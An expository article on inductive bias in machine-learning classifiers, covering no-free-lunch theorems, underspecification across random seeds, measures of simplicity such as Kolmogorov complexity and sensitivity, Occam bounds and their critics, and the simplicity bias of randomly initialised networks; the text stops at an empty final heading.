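# Inductive bias and Occam's razor in classifiers: why models prefer certain solutions among many that fit the data

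## Why the training data alone cannot choose the classifier

Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner choose one solution over another that fits the training data equally well. A vast number of rules fit any finite set of examples, so a learner needs some inductive bias to handle new cases. Neural networks tend to learn rules that are simple by one measure or another, so researchers compare their bias to Occam's razor, the principle of choosing the simplest explanation that fits the facts. The comparison doesn't specify what "simple" means or establish that the simple rule is the one the network's designer intended.

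A classifier is a program that gives each input one label from a fixed set, such as "cat" or "dog" for a photograph. Its designers fit it to training data, which are inputs with their correct labels. They hold back a second collection from the same source, the test data, to check how well the classifier labels inputs it wasn't trained on. A feature is a property of the input, such as colour or shape, that can be used to predict the label.

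A neural network's weights, often millions or billions of numbers, determine how it turns an input into a label. Training usually starts from random weights and adjusts them by gradient descent. The computer works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the error on the training data, shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats. Most developers use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), in which each step uses only a small random batch of examples. A random-number generator produces both the starting weights and the batches, and a single number, the seed, determines its output. If two training runs differ only in the seed, any difference between the resulting networks is due to chance.

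The function a classifier computes is its full assignment of labels to inputs. Two networks with quite different weights can compute the same function, so that no one could tell them apart from their outputs alone. Two networks can also agree on the training data and score alike on the test data, yet compute different functions. This causes trouble in practice because the difference may appear only after a distribution shift, a change between training and use in how often each combination of input and label occurs. A hospital can cause such a shift by buying new cameras, even if the classifier stays the same.

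### Counting the functions that fit

Suppose every input is a string of seven bits and every label is 0 or 1. There are 2⁷ = 128 possible inputs, so a function is a table with 128 entries, and there are 2¹²⁸ such tables, about 3 × 10³⁸. If the training data contain the correct labels of 64 inputs, the other 64 entries can still be filled in 2⁶⁴ ways, nearly 2 × 10¹⁹. All of the resulting functions fit the training data perfectly, but only one is correct on every input.

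For any input outside the training data, exactly half of the surviving functions give the label 1 and the other half give 0. A learner that picks a surviving function at random therefore has an independent 50% chance of labeling each unseen input correctly. On average it will get 32 of the 64 unseen inputs right, and it will get 48 or more right about once in 26,000 attempts. More training data would not improve its expected accuracy on unseen inputs. Even with 127 of the 128 labels known, two functions remain, and they disagree about the remaining input.

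Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, compared this random learner with real networks. They used a variant of SGD to train ten-layer networks, with enough units to express any function of seven bits, until the networks made no errors on the 64 training inputs. The random learner scored at chance, as expected from the count. A network with ordinary settings did better than chance when the true function was simple, and poorly when it was very complex. Both learners had the same labels and the same 2⁶⁴ candidates, so the network's advantage on simple targets must have come from something other than the data.

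The computer scientist Tom Mitchell made the general argument in his 1980 report *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*. Suppose a learner keeps every function consistent with its examples and lets them all vote on each new input. The vote always ties because, as counted above, equal numbers of these functions give each label. The learner can repeat the labels in its training data but has no grounds for labelling anything else. Mitchell used "bias", with no implication of unfairness or error, to mean any basis for choosing one generalisation over another besides agreement with the examples.

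### Where a bias can enter

The bluntest way to narrow the choice of classifier is to restrict the set of allowed functions. A learner limited to straight lines cannot produce a curve, whatever the data. Convolutional networks, long the standard design for images, work partly this way. Compared with a network in which every unit connects to every pixel, they drop the long-range connections and make the remaining ones share weights, so they treat a pattern the same way wherever it appears in the image.

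Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, calls this a restriction bias and argues that it is usually better to use a soft bias, which allows every function but penalises some more than others. His running example is a polynomial of high degree, f(x) = Σⱼ wⱼxʲ, which the learner fits by minimising the misfit to the data plus a penalty Σⱼ γʲwⱼ², with γ greater than 1. The penalty on a coefficient grows steeply with its power j. If the points lie on a straight line, many polynomials pass through all of them, and the penalty leads the learner to the line. If the points follow a wiggly curve, the learner can still use the higher powers to fit it. Wilson compared plain polynomials of degree 2 and degree 15 with a penalised one of degree 15 on three problems of differing complexity. The penalised polynomial matched or beat the other two at every size of training set.

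Unlike a penalty, much of the bias in a neural network is not deliberately chosen. *The Relativity of Induction* (2020) traces a network's bias to its architecture (how many layers there are and how they connect), starting weights, training algorithm, stopping point, penalties and the formula that scores errors. The designers' selection of training examples and the order in which SGD processes them also affect the bias. Many networks have also been trained on something else first, so their starting weights already reflect other data.

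### The no-free-lunch theorem

A learner needs some bias, but in the 1990s David Wolpert showed that no particular bias can be proved best without assumptions about the world. In the case without noise, his theorem applies to any fixed set of training inputs that leaves out at least one possible input. If every possible target function, meaning every way of labelling the whole input set, is given the same weight, and errors are counted only on inputs outside the training set, then every learner has the same average error. With two labels, that average is exactly 1/2. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) gives the general form, which is (k − 1)/k for k labels.

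Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, prove a small version of the no-free-lunch result using bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds of bowl, and each kind is either tasty or not. Suppose a learner is trained on six kinds. The remaining two can be labeled in four ways. Whatever the learner predicts for them, it is right about both in one of the four cases, right about one in two cases, and wrong about both in the last. Its average error over the four cases is therefore 1/2, and the same is true of every other learner.

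Wolpert states in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* that, for any two algorithms A and B, there are as many targets on which A makes fewer errors than B as targets on which B makes fewer errors than A. This holds even if A is cross-validation, the standard practice of choosing the method that does best on held-out examples, and B chooses the method that does worst.

The tie between learners comes from averaging over all target functions with equal weight, so it does not show that all biases are equally good. Equal weighting assumes that the label of each unseen input is a fair coin toss, independent of everything seen so far, which makes learning impossible. Wolpert explicitly made no claim about how algorithms compare in practice. But he held that anyone who prefers one algorithm bears the burden of proof, since a departure from equal weights could favour its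 rival just as easily. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that equal weighting is itself a strong assumption about the world, and that Wolpert gave no adequate reason for it. They keep a weaker statement that needs no weighting. For every learner that works from data alone, there is some problem on which it does badly and another learner does well. This shows that every learner has a bias and that no bias suits every problem.

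Which bias suits real problems is then an empirical question. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) argues that real data are highly regular and that neural networks are biased towards regular functions. Random labels almost never compress. By the paper's counting bound, at most about one label sequence in a million can be compressed by 21 bits or more, whereas the labels of real datasets compress well. In one experiment, Goldblum and colleagues trained convolutional networks on tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays and advertisement clicks, rearranged into the shape of images. The networks generalised even though tables have no spatial layout for them to exploit. This is good evidence that one broad bias can serve many unrelated problems, but it covers only new inputs from the same source as the training data. A classifier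 can do well on those and still fail on inputs of another kind.

### Equal test scores, different functions

Testing rules out many of the bad functions that fit the training data, but not those that fail only on inputs unlike any in the test set. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it can return many classifiers that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. If these classifiers behave differently on other data, arbitrary details of training determine which behaviour the user gets.

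D'Amour and colleagues give an example from epidemiology that involves no neural network. Early in a simulated epidemic, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a patient stays infectious. The early case counts can be used to estimate this difference, but not β or D separately, so a high β with a short D can fit them exactly as well as a lower β with a longer D. When the researchers fitted the model by gradient descent, the final values of β and D depended on the starting value of D, and two pairs of values that fitted the observed cases identically could predict peaks that differed by orders of magnitude.

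"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" reports an experiment with 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. All were trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and they differed only in the random seed used in training. On the ordinary test images, the copies averaged 75.9% correct, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of those images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary images gave little indication of its accuracy on the pixelated ones. The lower average could mean that the training data led every copy to the same wrong rule, but that would not explain the spread between copies, since all of them had the same data.

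The team found a similar pattern in text. They trained the language model BERT from scratch five times, then adapted each copy 20 times to score how similar two sentences are, again varying only the seeds. All 100 models agreed well with human scores, with correlations from 0.87 to 0.90. They differed much more in how strongly they linked professions to gender, for instance by rating "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" than to "a woman is walking". The correlation between this tendency and the real share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the models, so a model did not need to rely heavily on gender to score well.

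Later work made the contrast between familiar and shifted inputs clearer. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained 1,000 smaller ResNets on ImageNet and separated real differences in quality from chance differences due to the finite test set. The standard deviation of true accuracy between seeds was only 0.034 percentage points on ordinary images but 0.257 points on sketches of the same kinds of object, more than seven times as much. Jordan could not explain why. He also found that the large version of BERT, which was used in the gender experiment, is unusually unstable. On another language task, its true accuracy varied about ten times as much between runs as that of the smaller version, so some of the spread that D'Amour and colleagues saw in text may be peculiar to that model.

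The random seed sometimes makes little difference. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) reports minimal variation between seeds for five kinds of model on three datasets with a built-in distribution shift. But agreement between seeds does not prove that only one function fits the data, because all the runs may share a bias that leads them to the same function. In *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022), Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad trained several models under a constraint that forced them to compute different functions, and these models used predictive features that ordinary training ignores.

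Most of these studies measure differences in accuracy, which don't show what rule each model has learned. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) tested this with two known rules. They trained 270 small Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to accept or reject strings of brackets. One rule requires a string to have as many closing as opening brackets, and the other also requires the brackets to nest properly. Every training string satisfied both rules or neither. All 270 models reached at least 99% accuracy on ordinary strings. The researchers then tried strings such as ")(", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but don't nest properly. Some models accepted nearly all of them, others rejected nearly all, and a small group judged strings by the first bracket alone. The seed affected the outcome,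 but the number of layers and weight decay, a penalty on large weights, mattered more. Models with one layer never learned the nesting rule. Weight decay pushed models with two layers towards the nesting rule and models with three towards the counting rule.

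## What "simple" means and when preferring it pays

A program for the bracket-counting rule adds one to a running total for each opening bracket, subtracts one for each closing bracket, and accepts the string if the total ends at zero. The nesting rule needs the same program plus a check that the total never falls below zero, so the counting rule is slightly simpler when measured by program length. A penalty on large weights, which is also supposed to favour simple solutions, pushed some of the Transformers towards nesting and others towards counting. Whether a learner prefers the simpler rule therefore depends on the measure of simplicity, and researchers use at least half a dozen.

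### Ways to measure simplicity

The description length of an object is the number of bits needed to write it in a fixed code. Any yes-or-no function of seven bits can be written in 128 bits, one for each entry in its table, but many useful functions have much shorter descriptions, such as "copy the first bit". Kolmogorov complexity, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x in a fixed programming language. For classifiers, the relevant quantity is K(Y|X), the length of the shortest program that takes the inputs X and prints their labels Y. Changing the language changes K by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates between the two languages. No algorithm can compute K in general. Finding a short program proves that K is low, but there is no general way to rule out a shorter one.

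Researchers estimate Kolmogorov complexity by compression. The Lempel-Ziv method, related to the one used in zip files, reads a string from left to right and cuts it into phrases, each the shortest stretch that has not occurred before. Repetitive strings yield fewer phrases than random ones, so the number of phrases can serve as an estimate of Kolmogorov complexity. But the method detects only repetition, so it cannot shorten the binary digits of π, even though a short program can print them.

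Other measures describe the shape of a function, and *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) collects several of them. One is the smallest number of flat pieces that the decision boundary, the surface separating inputs with different labels, needs to classify as well as the feature allows. A single straight cut is the simplest boundary. This number is hard to obtain outside toy problems. Another is frequency, or how rapidly the output varies as the input changes. A classifier whose label changes once between dark and bright images has a lower frequency than one whose label alternates every few shades.

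When the inputs are strings of bits, the usual counterpart is sensitivity. Take an input, flip each bit in turn, and count how many of the flips change the label. The sensitivity of a function of n bits is the average of that count over all 2ⁿ inputs:

s(f) = 2⁻ⁿ Σₓ (number of single-bit flips of x that change f(x))

The size of the weights, usually the sum of their squares, is a popular measure of simplicity because training can penalise it directly. A network with small weights tends to change its output slowly as the input changes. But weights of different sizes can compute the same function. In many networks, one can multiply all the weights in one layer by ten and divide those in the next layer by ten without changing any output. Ranking functions by this measure therefore requires finding the smallest weights that compute each one.

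Wilson uses a related quantity called effective dimensionality, Σᵢ λᵢ/(λᵢ + α). Each λᵢ measures how sharply the training error curves as the weights move in one direction, and α is a constant. A sharply curved direction adds nearly 1 to the sum and a flat one adds almost nothing, so a network with a million weights can have a low effective dimensionality. Rescaling the layers distorts flatness too, and Wilson acknowledges that one can construct flat solutions that generalise no better than sharp ones.

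Simplicity can also be relative to a particular network. A feature, such as colour, is simple for a network if a linear formula can accurately recover it from the activity of the network's hidden units before any training. This is close to availability, which is how easily a model can extract and use a feature, regardless of how well the feature predicts the label. Paren expects all these measures to agree fairly well except on specially constructed functions, since each reflects in some way how much information it takes to describe the function.

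### Parity: a short program with the highest sensitivity

Parity is the best-known function on which the measures disagree. A parity function outputs 1 if an odd number of chosen input bits are ones, and 0 otherwise. A short program can compute it by adding the chosen bits and taking the remainder after division by two. But flipping any chosen bit changes the output, so the parity of all seven bits has a sensitivity of 7, the highest possible value.

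| Function of seven bits | Description length | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | very short | 0 |
| 1 only if all seven bits are 1 | short | 0.11 |
| Copy of the first bit | short | 1 |
| Majority vote of the bits | short | 2.19 |
| Table filled in by tossing a coin | about 128 bits | about 3.5 |
| Parity of all seven bits | short | 7 |

Tables filled in at random have the longest descriptions of any functions, yet on average they are only half as sensitive as parity. The gap in description length between a random table and parity grows quickly with input size. For 20-bit inputs, a random table takes about a million bits to describe, while the program for parity is hardly longer than it is for smaller inputs.

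By most of the other measures parity is complex too. As the number of ones rises from zero to seven, the label changes at every step, so a boundary made of parallel planes needs seven of them, where a majority vote needs one. Parity also has the highest possible frequency. If the two labels are +1 and −1, every function of n bits is a weighted sum of parities,

f(x) = Σ_T c_T χ_T(x),

where T runs over all sets of bits and χ_T is the parity of the bits in T. The number of bits in T, written |T|, acts as the frequency of the term. The squares of the weights add up to 1, and the sensitivity of f equals Σ_T |T| c_T², which is its average frequency. Seven-bit parity puts all its weight on the single term with seven bits.

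This makes parity hard to learn from examples. In Paren's experiments, the input has d bits, the label is the parity of half of them, and the network has to work out which half. There are 252 possible choices when d = 10 and 184,756 when d = 20, although 18 bits are enough to specify any choice at d = 20. A guess that is wrong about a single bit predicts the label no better than a coin toss, so a learner gets no sign that it is close. Paren uses d to control how available a feature is without changing its predictivity. If a network struggles with parity, a preference for short programs cannot fully explain its bias.

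### A guarantee for short hypotheses

The standard argument that short descriptions help prediction comes from *Occam's razor* (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, 1987). Suppose a learner finds a classifier that correctly labels all m training examples, drawn independently from one source, and that takes up b bits in a code chosen before anyone saw the data. The argument puts an upper limit on the classifier's error rate on new examples from the same source.

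Start with a single bad hypothesis, one whose true error rate is greater than ε. It labels a random example correctly with probability below 1 − ε, so it gets all m right with probability below (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most 2ᵇ hypotheses of b bits. The probability that at least one bad hypothesis among them fits all the data is no greater than the sum of their separate probabilities, 2ᵇ e^(−εm). Set this equal to δ, the risk of being misled that one is willing to accept, and solve for ε:

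ε = (b ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m

With probability at least 1 − δ, every b-bit hypothesis that fits the m examples has a true error rate of at most ε.

With 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the limit for a 100-bit hypothesis is (69.3 + 3.0)/1,000, or about 0.07. For a 1,000-bit hypothesis it is about 0.70, which is almost worthless, since tossing a coin gives an error rate of 0.5. Lowering the longer hypothesis's limit to 0.07 would take about 9,600 examples. Nearly all of the limit comes from b ln 2, the term that accounts for choosing among many hypotheses after seeing the data. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, gives the corresponding limit for a single classifier that is fixed first and then makes no errors on m fresh examples as ln(1/δ)/m, which here is 0.003.

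Blumer and colleagues also considered computing time. For some kinds of hypothesis, finding the shortest one that fits the data is NP-hard, so no fast method is known and probably none exists. As Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025) explain in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, a fairly short hypothesis is good enough. If the true rule has length ℓ, an "Occam algorithm" may return a hypothesis of length up to ℓᶜmᵅ, where c is at least 1 and α is less than 1. The hypothesis may grow with the number of examples, m, but more slowly than m, so b/m still shrinks towards zero and the limit on the error shrinks with it.

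### Simplicity as code length and as probability

Few real classifiers fit their data perfectly, and the principle of minimum description length allows for errors. Imagine a sender who must transmit the labels to a receiver who already has the inputs. The sender uses a two-part code, which consists of a hypothesis h followed by whatever the receiver needs to correct its mistakes. The best hypothesis minimises the total,

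L(h) + L(Y | X, h).

Sending 1,000 binary labels directly takes 1,000 bits. A 100-bit rule that is wrong on 5% of them needs about 290 more bits to mark the errors, for a total of about 390. The sender transmits the rule only once, so a longer and more accurate rule becomes worthwhile as the number of labels grows. Goldblum and colleagues apply this two-part code to networks that output a probability p(y|x) for each label. The second part, which encodes the labels, then takes −Σᵢ log₂ p(yᵢ|xᵢ) bits, plus at most two. Ordinary training reduces this sum. They compressed trained image networks and added up the bits for the labels, the weights and the decompression program. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs, the total was far smaller than the number of bits needed to send the labels directly.

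Ray Solomonoff's prior, which dates from 1964, turns length into probability. Before any data arrive, each hypothesis gets a weight of

P(h) ∝ 2^(−K(h)),

so every extra bit halves the weight. The learner then updates these weights by Bayes' rule as examples come in. It never rules out a hypothesis merely for being long. The derivation of the Occam bound works for any prior fixed in advance, with ln(1/P(h)) in place of b ln 2. Wilson uses a version that tolerates training errors. If R̂ is the error rate on the training data and R the true one, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

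R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2m).

Nobody can compute the Kolmogorov complexity K, so Wilson instead uses the size of the compressed model file plus a small correction. This keeps the bound valid but loosens it.

Bayesian model comparison penalises flexibility without a separate term for it. It scores a model by its marginal likelihood, the probability of the observed data averaged over the model's prior on its weights. The physicist David MacKay showed how to split this score into two factors. For a single weight w it is roughly

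p(D) ≈ p(D | ŵ) × (σ_posterior / σ_prior),

where ŵ is the best-fitting value, σ_prior the range of values that were plausible beforehand and σ_posterior the range that remains plausible afterwards. The ratio is the Occam factor. If the data narrow a weight to a hundredth of its original range, the score falls by a factor of 100, which corresponds to about 6.6 bits of code. A flexible model loses because it spread its probability over many data sets that did not occur.

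The marginal likelihood does not necessarily penalise a model for having more weights. Wilson criticises a well-known textbook by Christopher Bishop for concluding that it favours polynomials of middling degree, because that result depends on giving every coefficient the same prior range. If the range shrinks for higher powers, a polynomial of very high degree can have the highest marginal likelihood. Mingard and colleagues use a bound that connects this approach with the Occam bound. It replaces the prior probability of one function with the total prior probability of all the functions that fit the training data, which is the marginal likelihood.

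### Whether the bound justifies Occam's razor

The proof of the Occam bound uses the length of hypotheses, b bits, only to limit their number to 2ᵇ. The bound therefore holds for any equally small set of hypotheses, however long each one is. Shalizi (2010) illustrates this in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* with a deliberately absurd set. He numbers all possible rules and keeps only those whose number has the form p^(p^p), where p is a prime no greater than the number of examples. Most of these rules are enormously long programs. But for 1,000 examples there are only 168 such primes, so if one of the rules fits the data, its error rate is at most (ln 168 + ln 20)/1,000, or about 0.008, with 95% probability. This is much lower than the bound of 0.07 for 100-bit hypotheses.

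Although "the rule numbered p^(p^p)" is arguably itself a short description, Shalizi points out that a random list of about the same size would work just as well. The rules on a random list have short descriptions only in a language that has the list built in.

Judea Pearl had already made the general point in 1978. Sterkenburg (2023), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor: The core argument*, quotes Pearl's remark that simplicity "was only incidental to the analysis", because any equally small set of hypotheses would have given the same result. Sterkenburg considers the choice of language a deeper problem. Any hypothesis that is short in one language is long in some other language. Parity, again, is a single instruction in a language that can take remainders. In a language that allows only ANDs joined by ORs, the parity of seven bits needs 64 ANDs, one for each input with an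 odd number of ones.

In 2020 the philosopher Daniel Herrmann extended the criticism with an "Anti-Occam" algorithm, which searches only the most complex hypotheses and has the same guarantee. Keinath-Esmail and Louis reply that there may be no most complex hypotheses, because descriptions can be arbitrarily long. They add that a short list is useless unless it contains the target or something close to it. A learner that starts with short hypotheses and keeps raising the limit will eventually reach the target, while using some other short list requires knowing in advance that the target is on it. Shalizi answers that Herrmann's algorithm is well defined once the language is fixed, and that ordinary Occam algorithms depend on the language too. Both sides agree that the bound doesn't make simple hypotheses more credible. Keinath-Esmail and Louis defend simplicity as a convenient way to organise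 a search, and they accept that any other scale with a natural starting point would do.

Sterkenburg reaches a more positive conclusion by measuring the simplicity of a whole class of hypotheses. The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a class is the largest number of points that its members can label in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane can label three suitably placed points in all eight ways, but no set of four points in all sixteen, so their VC dimension is 3. This number does not depend on the notation used to describe the lines. It can also differ sharply from the number of parameters. The curves sin(αx) have a single parameter, α, but can produce every labelling of arbitrarily large sets of points, so their VC dimension is infinite.

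A learner that picks the best-fitting member of a class is guaranteed to do nearly as well on new data as the class's best member only if the class has finite VC dimension. The guarantee gets stronger as the dimension falls, which is a reason to keep the class small. But the best member of a small class may still be a bad classifier, and only knowledge of the problem can help to avoid that.

A sequel, Sterkenburg (2026), *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor: Regularization*, extends the argument to learners that trade some fit for simplicity. Such a learner uses a sequence of classes of increasing VC dimension and minimises the training error plus a penalty that depends on the hypothesis's class. The philosopher John Norton has argued that such an ordering helps only if it matches the facts of the subject, in which case a justification of simplicity would assume what it is meant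 to prove.

Sterkenburg argues that a learner that prefers simpler classes stands to gain a lot and lose little. With 100 nested classes of VC dimension 1 to 100 and δ = 0.05, if the best hypothesis is in the 25th class, the guaranteed margin of error by Sterkenburg's formula is about 44% smaller than for a learner that treats all the classes alike. If the best hypothesis is only in the last class, the margin is about 2% larger. The learner's result also helps its designer judge the ordering of the classes. A good fit from an early class is probably genuine, while a poor fit, or a hypothesis from a late class, is a reason to start again with a different sequence.

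This answers the charge of circularity, because the bet is reasonable even for someone who does not believe the world is simple. But the argument works for any ordering fixed in advance, and Sterkenburg accepts that the theory cannot pick one, so the argument gives no special support to short programs, small weights or low sensitivity. Sterkenburg also leaves open how far it applies to large networks that generalise well without an explicit penalty.

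### The argument from real data

Goldblum and colleagues argue that ordering solutions by Kolmogorov complexity suits real data. Real labels compress well, unlike most of the labellings that the no-free-lunch theorem averages over. The researchers also compressed convolutional networks they had trained on tabular data, such as airline delays, and put the compressed sizes into a bound like the one above. The resulting limits on error came close to the error rates on test data, so the networks' short descriptions were enough to account for most of their success, which a good test score alone would not have shown.

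The same team tested language models on number sequences produced by formulas that combine the number 2, the position i in the sequence, addition, multiplication and whole-number division. The formula (2 + i) × i, for example, gives 0, 3, 8, 15. They defined a sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest formula that produces it. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, gave sequences exponentially less probability as their complexity rose, much as Solomonoff's prior does. The larger versions of GPT-3 gave simple sequences more probability than the smaller versions did. Versions of the earlier GPT-2 with random weights also favored simple sequences, but less strongly.

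Goldblum and colleagues also question the custom of using small models for small data sets and large models for large ones. They averaged the outputs of GoogLeNet, a small image network that does well on CIFAR, and a much larger vision Transformer that does better on ImageNet, while penalising reliance on the Transformer. The combination did well on both kinds of data.

Another of their calculations is less helpful to their case. If someone uses 20,000 validation examples to choose the best of 100 million models, its validation error and test error will differ by less than 3.4 percentage points with 99% probability. This calculation gives every model the same weight, so the guarantee comes entirely from the number of models, as one would expect from Shalizi's argument.

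Wilson argues that bounds with a prior can explain why very large networks generalise, while VC dimension cannot. Such networks can fit random labels, so their class has an enormous VC dimension even when the labels are real. The size of the compressed network, by contrast, depends on what it has learned. Wilson reports a 2022 bound obtained in this way that limits the CIFAR-10 error rate of a network with millions of weights to at most 16.6%, with 95% probability.

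The marginal likelihood also differs between real and random labels. Wilson fitted a ResNet and a Gaussian process, a flexible statistical model that is not a neural network, to CIFAR-10 while replacing more and more labels with wrong ones. The Gaussian process still fitted every training label, and its accuracy on new images declined gradually. The marginal likelihood of both models fell as the share of wrong labels grew.

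These results do not refute the critics' mathematics. Wilson says the bound holds for any prior fixed in advance, and that a prior which suits the data badly only makes it loose. The new finding is that priors based on ordinary programming languages and file compression suit many real data sets, though nobody designed them for airline delays or photographs. That is a good empirical reason to prefer short descriptions on problems of this kind, but it is probably weaker than it looks, because the data sets are not a fair sample of all problems. A textbook that Sterkenburg cites suggests that researchers tend to ignore problems on which Occam's razor fails. Keinath-Esmail and Louis think the important question now is why the data that people care about are so simple, and they do not claim to answer it.

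All these guarantees also assume that new examples come from the same source as the training data. Suppose two rules of at most 100 bits both fit the 1,000 examples in the calculation above. Each is probably wrong on no more than about 7% of new examples from that source, so they disagree on fewer than 15%. After a distribution shift they could disagree on every example, and the bound gives no reason to expect the shorter rule to be correct.

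## The preference already present in a network with random weights

The networks that Mingard and colleagues trained on seven-bit functions beat a random learner when the target was simple. Much of this advantage exists before training begins. The function computed by an untrained network with random weights is far more likely to be simple than a function picked at random from all possible functions.

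### From weights to functions

A network with a given architecture turns every setting of its weights into exactly one function. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, studied this map by sampling. They drew all the weights at random, ran the network on every possible input, wrote down the resulting table of labels, and started again with new weights. The share of draws that give a function f is an estimate of its prior probability,

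P(f) = ∫ 1[M(θ) = f] p(θ) dθ.

Here θ stands for the weights, p(θ) for the distribution they come from, and M(θ) for the function they compute. The bracket equals 1 if that function is f and 0 otherwise.

A tiny network shows how uneven this prior can be. Suppose it has seven weights, one per input bit, and outputs 1 if the weighted sum of the bits is above zero. If all seven weights are negative, the sum is never above zero and the label is always 0. When each weight is as likely to be negative as positive, this happens in one draw out of 2⁷ = 128. A table picked uniformly at random from all 2¹²⁸ would be all zeros only once in 3 × 10³⁸ tries. Mingard, Rees and colleagues, in the *Supplementary Information* to their Occam's razor paper, cite a proof that this kind of network is equally likely to produce any number of 1s in its table. Only one table has no 1s, while a great many have roughly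 equal numbers of 1s and 0s, so a lopsided table is, on average, far more likely than a balanced one.

As *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) recounts, earlier work on Bayesian networks and on infinitely wide ones had already treated a random network as a prior over functions. Valle Pérez and colleagues added a measurement of how that prior varies with complexity. Their network had seven input bits and two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units. (A ReLU unit passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0.) They checked that it could express almost all of the 2¹²⁸ functions, and drew its weights up to 10¹⁰ times. When they ranked the functions from most to least common, the function at rank r had a probability of about

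P(r) = 1/(r ln 2¹²⁸) ≈ 1/(89r).

The most common function therefore accounts for about 1.1% of all draws, and the second for about half as much. The formula has no adjustable parameters, and the curve hardly changed when the researchers drew the weights from a different distribution. If the formula holds down to the last rank, the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude. That range is mostly extrapolation, because ten billion draws provide little information about functions rarer than one in ten billion. All the common functions had low Lempel-Ziv complexity.

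### Why a common function has to be simple

Valle Pérez and colleagues had expected this result because of a general bound on maps from inputs to outputs, which Dingle, Camargo and Louis published in 2018:

P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f)+b).

K(f) is the function's Kolmogorov complexity, estimated by compression. The constants a and b depend on the map but not on f.

The reasoning behind the bound is short. Suppose a function turns up once in 1,000 draws. At most 1,000 functions can be that common, since probabilities add up to 1. One can therefore describe the function indirectly, with a program that specifies the architecture, works out the probability of every function and lists them from most to least common. It then remains to give the function's position in the list, a number no greater than 1,000, which takes about ten bits. In general the position takes at most log₂(1/P(f)) bits, so if the program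 takes c bits,

K(f) ≤ log₂(1/P(f)) + c, and hence P(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f)+c),

leaving aside some small terms. A complex function cannot be common, because its being common would give it a short description.

The argument works only if c is small compared with K(f), so the map from weights to functions has to be simple. This map is simple for a neural network because a few lines of code specify the layers and units. The description does not need to include any particular weights, since the program runs through all of them.

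The bound is only an upper limit. As Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge, it does not prove that a map is biased, since a map that made all functions equally likely would also satisfy it. It also allows a simple function to be rare. Mingard and colleagues give the example of a function of five input bits that outputs 1 when the last two bits are equal. Its output table is just 1001 repeated eight times, yet it never appeared in 10⁸ draws. This function is the parity of two bits with the labels swapped, so parity seems to be difficult for random networks as well as trained ones. Such exceptions have little total probability, because a randomly drawn function usually lies fairly close to the bound.

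### Weakening the bias on purpose

Networks have a prior that favours simple functions and also generalise well, but this does not show that one causes the other. To test for a causal link, researchers need networks that differ in the strength of their bias and in little else. Mingard and colleagues describe a way to build them in the 2025 published version of *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*.

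The networks have ten layers of 40 units and use tanh, which maps any number to between −1 and 1. The weights come from a bell curve with spread σ_w. At a spread of 1, similar inputs stay fairly similar as they pass through the layers. At a spread of 8, which physicists call the chaotic regime, small differences grow from layer to layer, until inputs that differ in one bit can get unrelated labels. In the limit of infinite spread, depth and width, every label becomes an independent coin toss, so all functions are equally likely.

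The team drew 10⁸ sets of weights at each spread. The bias was weaker at a spread of 8, but they estimated that the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function.

That sounds like a strong preference, but there are very few simple functions. A string of K bits can take 2^K forms, so the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. With an ideal measure of complexity, half of all functions would sit at the very top of the scale. Suppose each function of complexity K has a probability proportional to 2^(−αK). The total probability of drawing some function of that complexity is then

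P(K) ∝ 2^K × 2^(−αK) = 2^((1−α)K).

If α is 1, the two factors cancel and the network is as likely to produce a simple function as a complex one. If α is 0.8, each complex function is still less likely than each simple one, but a group of functions 50 bits more complex is 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times as likely in total. Mingard and colleagues found that P(K) was nearly flat at a spread of 1, while at a spread of 8 almost all the probability was on complex functions.

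They then trained both kinds of network on 64 inputs, 1,000 times for each target, with new starting weights each time. On simple targets, the networks with spread 8 did much worse on the other 64 inputs than those with spread 1. Training at spread 1 most often produced a function somewhat simpler than the target, whereas at spread 8 it usually produced a more complex one. The gap in accuracy shrank as the targets became more complex, and both networks did badly on very complex ones. Both used the same algorithm and fitted the data perfectly, but training did not make up for the weaker prior at spread 8.

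### Capping the complexity

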